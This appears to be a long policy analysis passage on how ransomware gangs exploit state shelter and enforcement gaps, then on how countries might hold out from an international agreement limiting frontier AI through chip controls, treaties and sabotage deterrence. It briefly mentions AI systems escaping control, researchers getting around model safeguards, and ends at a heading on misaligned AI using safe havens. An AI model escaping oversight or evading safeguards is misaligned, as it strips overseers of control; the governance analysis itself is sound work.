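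Some gangs also work for the intelligence services. In 2022 somebody leaked two years of internal chats from Conti, one of the biggest Russian groups. According to the chats, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, asked Conti to hack a journalistic organisation. Conti's leaders did so and passed on what they found. Nershi and Grossman conclude that such groups are independent criminals who do the government occasional favours, and that the government can deny responsibility for them.

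In an older case of the same kind, American prosecutors in 2017 charged two FSB officers with directing two criminal hackers in a huge theft of Yahoo account data. Interpol had already issued a Red Notice for one of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, but according to the indictment the officers used him instead of arresting him. The other, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada. Police arrested him there, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison.

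### From tolerance to selective enforcement

Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about hackers, has followed this relationship in three reports. The first, *Dark Covenant* (2021), distinguished direct links, such as an FSB officer who had been a cybercriminal, from indirect ones, in which the state uses a gang's people or tools without a traceable order. In other cases there was only a tacit agreement, in which officials ignored crimes that suited the state.

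In 2021 the United States began to press Russia harder, after gangs had attacked an American fuel pipeline, a meat producer and the software company Kaseya. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0*, published in January 2023, reports that DarkSide, REvil and Avaddon stopped extorting victims around the time Presidents Biden and Putin met in June 2021, though REvil attacked Kaseya two weeks after the meeting and only then went offline. Two Russian-language forums also banned discussion of ransomware. But the pause was short, and attacks on energy and transport companies continued in 2022.

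In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of REvil at America's request. Many observers saw the arrests as an attempt to gain leverage before Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The cases that followed concerned stolen payment cards and malicious software, rather than REvil's attacks on American companies. In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four men to between four and a half and six years. In June 2025 four more received five years but were released because of the time they had already spent in detention. These penalties were somewhat harsher than the suspended sentences Recorded Future reports. An American court sentenced a Ukrainian REvil affiliate, extradited from Poland, to 13 years and seven months.

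The war brought some gangs closer to the state. Conti declared its support for the Russian government, while other groups split up or tried to stay out of politics. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0*, which covers May 2024 to September 2025, argues that by 2025 Russia had moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. It bases this on differences in how the authorities treated three groups of people.

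The leaders of the Conti ransomware group fared best with Russian authorities. German police identified Vitalii Kovalev as the group's head, and in May 2025 he and three associates were added to the European Union's most wanted list. Recorded Future saw no Russian action against any of the four. In leaked chats from another gang, a malware developer claimed that Kovalev had links to the FSB. Russian police detained several less prominent Conti members but released at least one.

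Money launderers fared worse. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and two related services, which the United States accused of laundering more than $1 billion. About a week later Russian investigators announced they had detained nearly 100 people and seized $16 million in roubles. An operation that large must have taken more than a week to prepare, so the Russian authorities had probably been watching Cryptex for some time.

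The third group ran Aeza, a hosting company whose customers included ransomware gangs. Russian police arrested its chief executive and a co-founder in April 2025, but the case concerned a drug market on its servers that sold to Russians. Recorded Future believes Russia protects people who supply intelligence and gives up those who only handle money or who cause trouble at home.

Governments can also trade convicted hackers in negotiations. In August 2024 Russia recovered Roman Seleznev, a payment card thief whose father was a member of parliament, and Vladislav Klyushin, whose company had contracts with the Kremlin. Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, was returned in February 2025. None of them led a ransomware gang, but a well-connected gang leader could reasonably hope for the same treatment if foreign police caught him.

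Recorded Future's account is plausible, but almost any Russian behaviour would fit it, because the company reads an arrest as a show for foreigners and a lack of arrests as protection. Much of its evidence comes from criminals' chats, and criminals may exaggerate their connections to impress or frighten each other. Rivalry between agencies could also explain the pattern of arrests. The Investigative Committee pursued Cryptex, while Conti's alleged friends were in the intelligence services.

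### Attacks before elections

Nershi and Grossman looked for political motives without relying on such chats. They collected the names of 4,194 victims that gangs had posted on leak sites between May 2019 and May 2022. Eight Russia-based groups accounted for 1,910 of them, and 47 groups based elsewhere or in unknown locations accounted for the rest. Nershi and Grossman then compared the number of attacks per day in six rich democracies before national elections and at other times. Five of the six held an election during those three years.

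Russia-based groups made about 0.27 more attacks a day in a country during the month before its election, and about 0.4 more during the two or three months before. Nershi and Grossman describe these figures as percentage increases in the chance of an attack, but their model measures the number of attacks. In a separate test, the probability of at least one attack on a given day rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. They found no statistically significant increase for the other groups.

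The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the estimate for the other groups was also positive, at about 0.2 extra attacks a day, though too imprecise to rule out zero. The sample is also very small, at five elections, and one of them was Italy's presidential election, in which members of parliament and regional delegates vote instead of the public. Even if the increase is real, it does not prove that anyone ordered the attacks. Nershi and Grossman suggest that hackers hired by the state for other work before an election might use the same break-ins to earn ransoms for themselves.

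They also expected gangs with state support to attack richer companies, but found no evidence of this. Overall, the results are more consistent with a government that occasionally benefits from criminals than with one that directs their daily work.

### North Korea's own thieves

The North Korean state steals cryptocurrency itself. Its hackers took about $2 billion in 2025, roughly 59 percent of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year, according to Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*. They took about $1.5 billion of that in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. Nershi and Grossman cite an earlier estimate that North Korea had stolen at least $1.75 billion in all such hacks by 2021, so its hackers may now take more in a year than they once took in several.

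North Korean hackers have used ransomware too, but most of this money comes from theft, which victims cannot prevent by refusing to pay. Pressure on the host government is also less likely to work than in Russia, because North Korea would lose its own income, whereas Russian officials could stop sheltering a gang without losing much public revenue. North Korea is already on the FATF's black list.

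Other states can still stop some of the money. In 2016 North Korean hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million because banks blocked or reversed most of the transfers. Cryptocurrency transfers pass through fewer such checks, and the best chance to stop the hackers comes when they exchange stolen coins for ordinary money.

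### What other governments do without Russia

The largest joint police campaign is Operation Endgame, which Europol announced in May 2024. It first targeted programs that criminals use to prepare a ransomware attack, then expanded to networks of infected computers and money launderers. Police seized servers and domains in cooperating countries. They also published videos meant to make the criminals distrust their partners and inform on each other.

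Forum users became more suspicious. Recorded Future found fewer open advertisements for affiliates from established gangs, and some groups began to ask newcomers for deposits of about $5,000. But at least 21 new affiliate programmes opened between May 2024 and September 2025. Police disrupted Lumma, a password-stealing program, in May 2025, but it was publicly on sale again by the end of August.

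Britain's National Crime Agency led a similar operation against LockBit in February 2024 and took over the group's website. Three months later, Britain, the United States and Australia named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as LockBit's leader and imposed sanctions on him. Their police could not reach him, but companies in those countries could now break the law by paying LockBit, which gave affiliates a good reason to work with another group. The agency said that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports that police also found LockBit had kept data after victims paid to have it deleted. This gave later victims of any gang a reason not to pay.

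Sanctions on cryptocurrency exchanges have had a more mixed record. The United States sanctioned Garantex, a Moscow-based exchange, in April 2022 for dealing with ransomware gangs and drug markets. Garantex carried on for almost three years because most of its customers were Russians who did not need American banks. But it depended on servers in Germany and Finland, and on a dollar-linked coin called Tether. In March 2025 police seized the servers, and the company behind Tether froze about $28 million. Police in India arrested one of the alleged administrators while he was on holiday there.

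The customers soon moved to Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan. The US Treasury, which sanctioned Grinex that August, said that Garantex employees had created it to avoid sanctions and that customers recovered their money through a new coin linked to the rouble. Access to Tether was a chokepoint, but the new coin let customers get around it.

Hosting companies adapt in the same way. Aeza moved some of its infrastructure to companies in Serbia and Britain after the United States sanctioned it in July 2025. Another provider, Stark Industries, shifted part of its network to Moscow before it was sanctioned, having probably learned from press reports that sanctions were coming.

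Arrests abroad do more lasting damage to the people they reach. Between June and early September 2026, the United States extradited three Russians in separate cybercrime cases (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June*, 2026). Police had detained them in Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand (Benchmark.pl, *Trzy ekstradycje. Rosjanie sprowadzeni do USA w sprawach cyberoszustw*, 2026). Not all of these cases involved ransomware. The man detained in Georgia faces charges over a bank fraud with confirmed losses of roughly $14.6 million (Warminsky, *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*, 2026).

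Other suspects were not Russian. An Armenian extradited from Ukraine pleaded guilty over the Ryuk ransomware in July 2026, according to Muncaster's *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge* (2026). In November, Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh, to the United States. In *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses him of attacking schools and hospitals. His team allegedly worked for the INC and Lynx gangs, and its break-ins led to ransom demands of $500 million, according to Greig's *Kazakh ransomware hacking suspect extradited from Italy* (2026). INC still ranked among the most active groups in Coveware's cases in the third quarter.

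Governments coordinate much of their work against ransomware through the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States started in 2021 with about 30 partners. It had 68 members by its 2024 summit, and Russia is not one of them. Members share information about gangs and their cryptocurrency accounts. In 2023 about 40 of them pledged that their national governments would not pay ransoms. The pledge does not bind hospitals, cities or companies, which are the usual victims.

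### Limits on payment

A hospital that would lose $5 million while its computers are down saves money by paying a $1 million ransom, but its payment finances attacks on others. This is the usual argument for banning payments, since gangs would have little reason to attack hospitals if they believed none could pay. The objection is that the first victims under a ban would suffer losses before gangs were convinced, and some might never recover their data.

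Governments have so far moved cautiously on ransom payments. Since the end of May 2025, Australia has required businesses with revenue above 3 million Australian dollars to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. Britain proposed in January 2025 to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, but Recorded Future found later that year that this had not yet become law. A partial ban like this could push gangs towards private companies that are still allowed to pay.

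In August 2024 the ransomware gang Hunters International announced that it would stop locking files and only steal data, because ransom payments had fallen sharply. It complained that even attacks on critical infrastructure earned nothing if the authorities did not allow the victim to pay.

### More attacks and fewer payments

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, publishes the most widely used estimates of what gangs earn. It revises them upwards as it identifies more accounts. The payment rates in the table come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

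| Year | First estimate of ransoms paid | Latest estimate | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $814 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million | expected to reach $900 million | 28.8% |

Headlines such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compare the first estimate of payments in 2025 with the revised estimate for 2024. The first estimates for the two years are almost equal, so payments probably did not fall in 2025. They did fall in 2024, after police disrupted LockBit and after another large gang, ALPHV, disappeared with its affiliates' money.

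About 64 percent of victims paid in 2024. In 2025, claimed attacks rose by half but only 29 percent of victims paid, so there were about 43 paying victims for every 64 the year before. If those figures are right, a third fewer victims paid and, because the total paid was steady, the average payment rose by roughly half. The median rose much more, from $12,738 to $59,565, as more gangs went after larger victims.

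Attack figures are less reliable than payment figures. Most come from leak sites, where gangs mainly list victims who have refused to pay. If gangs attack 1,000 companies and 600 pay before their names appear, the sites list 400. If gangs attack another 1,000 the following year and only 300 pay, the sites list 700, a 75 percent increase with no change in the number of attacks. Gangs also invent or recycle victims. When a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 opened a site in January 2025, other groups had already listed about 90 percent of the victims on it.

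Claimed attacks have nevertheless kept rising, which is hard to explain by these effects alone now that the payment rate has largely stopped falling. The security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 in the first half of 2026, up 6 percent from a year earlier (inside-it.ch, *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr*, 2026). Another firm, NCC, counted 1,073 victim organisations in August alone (Palmer, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*, 2026). The research site Comparitech counted a record 2,627 attacks in the third quarter (Coker, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026). These trackers use different sources, so their figures cannot be added together.

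Estimates of how many victims pay differ even more. Victims paid in just over 20 percent of Coveware's incidents in the third quarter of 2026. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites a rate below 21 percent in another negotiating firm's cases and 31 percent in a wider study by Verizon. SC Media reports 54 percent, based on data from the security company Proofpoint. Negotiating firms see only the victims who hire them, who may be better prepared than companies that pay quietly on their own.

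Police action is one reason attacks can rise while payments do not. It has broken up large gangs, and their affiliates have joined or founded smaller ones, often using software copied from older groups. No group accounted for more than 6 percent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest groups' share of the activity observed by the security company Check Point fell below half. Small gangs can carry out many attacks, but The Record reports that some of their software is so poor that victims can unlock their files without paying.

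Victims have also become less afraid of leaks. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of victims paid the CL0P gang after a mass data theft in 2021, when stealing data without locking it was still new. Since then, companies have learned that they must still tell customers and regulators about the theft if they pay, and that nobody can check whether a gang has deleted its copy.

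### Two cybercrime treaties

The older treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. Its members agree to outlaw hacking and related crimes, quickly preserve electronic evidence for each other and keep a contact point open at all hours. About 80 countries belong to it, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and most of Europe, but not China or India. Russia never signed, although it belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022. It objected in particular to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another member country with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it.

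Russia instead proposed a new treaty at the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. About 70 governments, including Russia, China and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. Human rights groups and technology companies oppose the treaty because it also requires members to share electronic evidence about any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, a category that in some countries includes criticising the government.

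Russia has signed the treaty but may still refuse to hand over Kovalev or Khoroshev. Signing alone does not bind a state, and the treaty takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. Even then, extradition remains subject to the law of the country that receives the request. A state that refuses because the suspect is its own citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors, as the Budapest Convention also requires. The prosecutors may then find too little evidence, or a court may impose a light sentence. Russia could therefore comply nominally in every case without sending anyone abroad.

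The Budapest Convention is more useful outside the havens. Italy, Cyprus, Georgia and Ukraine are all members and have all recently handed suspects to the United States. Extradition treaties and national laws usually govern the handover, but the convention ensures that the same acts are crimes in both countries and helps police collect evidence before it disappears.

### How much depends on shelter

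An analysis from the University of Washington argues that pressure on the Russian government matters more than pressure on the gangs, because it leads the state to take the steps that make gangs suddenly collapse. The events of 2021 partly support this, but DarkSide closed in May, before the presidents met, saying it had lost its servers and some of its money. The following month, the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom the pipeline company had paid. The gang may have feared American action as much as a change in Russian policy.

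Shelter explains why the effects of takedowns don't last. If the developers stay free, they can rent new servers, choose a new name and recruit again. LockBit had a new site running within a week of the police operation against it.

Others put more weight on weak defences and easy payment. Trent argues that insurance, recovery services and quiet payments have turned extortion into a self-sustaining market. Many attackers also operate without a haven. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on Marks & Spencer and two other retailers. If teenagers in Britain can carry out such attacks, closing Russia to ransomware gangs would leave much of the problem in place.

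The payment figures partly support this second view. The share of victims who paid fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, while Russia's protection of the leading gangs hardly changed. Better backups, legal risk and distrust of the gangs seem to have reduced payment more than diplomacy did. But the gangs made up for much of the loss by demanding more from those who still paid, which they could do because their most experienced members remained free.

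Governments outside Russia can require better defences and restrict ransom payments by themselves, but they have less influence over whether Russia shelters the gangs. A gang that supplies intelligence is useful to Russia even if it earns no ransoms, so falling profits might drive out ordinary criminals and leave the groups with the closest ties to the state.

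## Holdouts from an international agreement on AI

Far fewer countries could shelter a company that trains leading AI models than could shelter a ransomware gang. The company needs many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, while a gang can work from a few rented servers.

No binding global agreement yet restricts frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so companies have no international limit to escape. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy and does not limit how capable a model may be. The evidence about holdouts therefore comes from proposals, comparisons with other regimes, and existing US controls on AI chip exports.

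### Who would stay out

How much a holdout matters depends on what the agreement is for. If members agree to test commercial models before release, a small country that skips the tests weakens the agreement only slightly. If they agree to prevent superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at all cognitive tasks), they face a weakest-link problem. Supporters of such a ban believe a single project anywhere could kill everyone, in which case one successful holdout would undo every other country's restraint.

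Governments could stay out of an AI agreement, or fail to enforce it, for the same reasons as in other regimes. A country with cheap power might sell space for data centres as Liberia sells ship registrations, and a weak state might sign but be unable to carry out inspections. AI adds the fear of depending on foreign technology. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop in June 2026, reports that this fear drives the debate in many middle powers and emerging economies, where large cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control seem remote by comparison. To such a government, a limit on new models could look like a way for the United States and China to keep their lead.

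A holdout could do harm without building a superintelligence itself. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expects several problems:

- Members could secretly move forbidden research to a non-member.
- Researchers could emigrate there, and even a few would help because so few people have the skills.
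- Companies there could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their own governments to leave or never join.
- Members would have to pay for watching it, which is a particular burden for small countries.

### Which parts of AI can move

Nussbaum predicted in 2023 that AI would go offshore as finance has. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a party in a neighbouring country, though the firm's own country forbids it. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys data from a country with weak privacy law and leases a data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. He adds that shipowners escape strict rules by choosing which country's flag to fly, even though ships are huge and easy to track, so software owners should be able to escape rules even more easily.

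A flag protects a ship because no state owns the high seas, but a data centre always stands on some state's territory. In Nussbaum's example, Brazil could inspect or close the data centre regardless of Bermuda's law. The offshore companies would hide the owner and the profits, but not the computers. The most important holdout is therefore the state where the computers are located.

| Part of the business | How easily it moves |
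|---|---|
| Model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model | A file of 1 terabyte takes about 13 minutes on a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second |
| The company's legal seat | A few days and a registration fee |
| Service to customers | Works across borders unless a government blocks it |
| Leading researchers | Can emigrate, though probably only a few hundred are critical |
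| A large data centre | Needs a new building and a large power supply; the fastest took about four months to build |
| The most advanced chips | Come from a handful of suppliers whose governments can refuse to sell |

Nussbaum conceded that the best systems were large, expensive and owned by firms with a lot to lose, but he expected them to become smaller and spread. He was largely right about uses such as cheap propaganda, because anyone can now download a capable model and run it on a few chips. However, a haven's chips and power supply limit how much training of leading models it can host, no matter how many AI companies it registers.

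### Certificates for countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country might have to license models that need more than a set amount of computation to train, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would check the country's laws and how well it enforced them, as the FATF does with money laundering.

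A holdout would lose trade. Members would stop importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries chips and other inputs. Aviation already works this way. The American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this rule a government that kept trading with a holdout would risk losing its own certificate. For states that cannot comply, they suggest that the organisation could inspect firms on the government's behalf and leave the government to impose any penalty.

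The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they warn that if a few key markets left, others might follow until the strict version of the agreement collapsed. Great powers all want safe aircraft, but their interests in AI diverge more.

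Their plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by putting a project under its defence ministry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws in many of these jurisdictions also exempt defence and national security, as the EU's AI Act does. Governments often do not publish their rules on military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

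### Chips for members only

Trade in chips is easier to control than trade in software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number. Later, inspectors would trace chips from owner to owner and audit some at random.

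This could work because so few companies make the chips. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips use. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each controlled item of nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

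Price alone would not stop a small state. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. A country with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025, could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 23 days by using them at half their maximum speed. This amount of computation matches the limit in the strictest of the proposed treaties, though it is only about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

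Belfield acknowledges that his argument would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. Controls on new sales also do not remove chips already sold.

A global treaty may not be the best tool for controlling chip sales. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds a strong case for international oversight of companies that rent out computing power, but a weaker or mixed one for chip distribution. This may be because a few governments can restrict chip sales by themselves, whereas rented computing power comes from data centres in many countries.

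### A treaty that applies to non-members

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who also work at MIRI, drafted much harsher terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

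The treaty gives non-members reasons to join and penalizes them for staying out. A country that joins could use the coalition's computers for permitted purposes, and the richer members could help pay for its inspections. A country that refuses would get no advanced chips or chip-making equipment. Members would also have to stop their citizens and companies, wherever they are, from helping it with banned research.

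If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", normally beginning with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Every member would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, provided it was necessary and proportionate.

Treaties generally bind only the states that accept them, so members that wanted to use force against a holdout would have to rely on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. The Charter mentions self-defence in response to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not extend that to an AI training run. Using force against a country with nuclear weapons would also be extremely dangerous.

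The precedents also suggest that pressure sometimes fails. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against their spread. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also built them. Four failures are tolerable for a treaty meant to keep the number of nuclear states low, but would be far too many for one that must prevent even a single superintelligence.

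Holdouts can also tempt members to leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a case in which China and the NATO countries have signed an agreement, and a country that has not signed obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would want time to stay ahead.

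Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make a departing country give up or disable its large groups of chips. Their rule makes leaving unattractive, but it may also discourage governments from joining. Finke's rule, which allows a quick exit, is easier to accept, but it means that one determined outsider could end the whole agreement within months. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up, and they would need a quick exit less if they could.

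### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers need no international agreement on AI. If one of them tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking and eventually by attacking data centres, and fear of this would deter them all from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI powers.

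Such an arrangement cannot have holdouts, because nobody has to join it. For terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on other measures, such as keeping track of chips, stopping smugglers and protecting model weights from theft.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that deterrence through the threat of sabotage would be stable. Each project would need security good enough to keep criminals out, yet poor enough for rival governments to see its progress and interfere. A rival that misjudged that progress might attack too early or too late, and the victim might retaliate. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. Deterrence also becomes less stable as training needs fewer chips, because smaller projects are easier to hide.

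### What chip controls have achieved

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the closest thing to a test of these ideas. Smugglers soon got around them by buying chips through companies in third countries and shipping them on to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China this way in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. Even the lowest estimate is ten times the number of chips in the 23-day example above.

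The second gap was that a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, because the chips never entered China. This was displacement, as in banking, except that the American government could still regulate the chips.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. Because of the risk of smuggling, sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand also now requires a licence, unless the recipient qualifies for an exemption for American-owned companies.

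The rule needs no treaty with Malaysia, because data centre operators there still want to buy American-designed chips. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms getting around existing restrictions through third countries. It also says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen that before.

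The change resembles the one automatic exchange made to banking. The old controls depended only on where a chip was, while the new rule also depends on who is using it. Shell companies will therefore cause the same difficulty as they do in banking. A data centre in Singapore may rent chips to a local firm without knowing that a Chinese company owns the firm.

The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect. If it works, Chinese companies that have relied on rented chips will have to make do with chips they already own, smuggled chips and chips made in China. That would probably slow them down but not stop them.

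### Eighteen days in June

A government has even more power over a model that runs on its own territory. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary informed the AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that they were offline worldwide for 18 days, until the public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

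The order followed reports that security researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order's legal basis is also disputed, because the government relied on export law even though a foreigner who uses a model on an American server does not take the software out of the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to assess such risks and choose proportionate remedies.

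No tax or shipping authority has ever shut down a service worldwide so quickly. But only the United States could give this order effectively, because Anthropic is an American company. If a haven hosted an equally dangerous model, other governments would have to persuade the haven to act, block the service at their own borders, or attack the data centre.

The order may also have made a future agreement harder. According to Stanford FSI, the main reaction abroad was alarm that the United States had a "kill switch", which strengthened the case for countries to control their own AI. Workshop participants discussed offering countries assured access to leading models in return for safety commitments. Countries have less reason to accept that offer now that they have seen access disappear overnight. However, many national AI plans still lack money and expertise, so most countries will depend on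 foreign models for some time.

### What weakens the hold on chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Their treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. The table uses the estimate to show how long 16 of these chips, running at half speed, would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the start.

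| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 54 days |

The calculation ignores practical problems, such as fitting a large model into the memory of 16 chips, but it may also understate the trend. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate a gain of about sixfold a year, which would cut the time to 41 days after only two years. Because of such gains, Scher and colleagues want to ban some research as well as large training runs. Members could enforce such a ban at home, but a holdout could continue the research and publish it, which would make every hidden group of chips more useful.

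Open weights would also weaken an agreement, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. An order like the one in June would achieve little against such a model, because people could keep running their own copies. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published the weights of R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and OpenAI has published those of gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Both figures are above the draft treaty's limit, so a holdout could start from a model that members would no longer be allowed to train.

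The treaty limits further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which a non-member with 1,000 H100s could reach in less than three days. It would still need chips to run the model for many users, and without new supplies its existing ones would wear out. Open weights therefore help a holdout catch up more than they help it take the lead.

Chips made in China could eventually remove the chokepoint. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says China is making slow progress in replacing each foreign step of production. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. But every new American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. If China joined an agreement, its chip industry would become another point of control. If it stayed out, it could sell chips to other holdouts, much as Russia has offered its flag to tankers that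 other registries expelled.

Of these three trends, cheaper training seems the most serious threat to a lasting agreement. Members could stop publishing new weights, and China might join, but governments have little experience stopping research that a few people can do on ordinary computers.

### When the holdout is a leading power

None of the proposals deals well with a refusal by the United States or China. Trager and colleagues expect that losing a key market could cause certification to break down. Belfield's agreement builds on American export controls, and the MIRI treaty gives both countries a veto. Only Hendrycks and colleagues start from rivalry between great powers, and their remedy could lead to war.

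The United States has a discouraging record in other regimes. It receives more bank data than it sends, its companies are exempt from part of the global minimum tax, and it has largely stopped collecting the names of company owners. Other governments accepted this because they needed the American market or feared retaliation.

AI differs from financial secrecy because a holdout would share the danger it creates. The United States loses little when a Latin American hides money in Florida, but it would not be safe from a superintelligence that escaped control in California. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe in that danger, each would have a selfish reason to stop developing superintelligence, provided it could check that the other had stopped too. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough to do so in 2025.

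Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two countries would therefore gain more time than any campaign against small havens, but such a campaign would still be needed.

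Other countries can put some pressure on a leading power. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply machines, chips and memory that American AI companies cannot easily replace, and China refines most of the world's rare earth metals. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, as does the Netherlands through NATO. Even if all these countries cut off supplies, American companies would still have more than enough chips to train new models.

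## Could a misaligned AI use safe havens?

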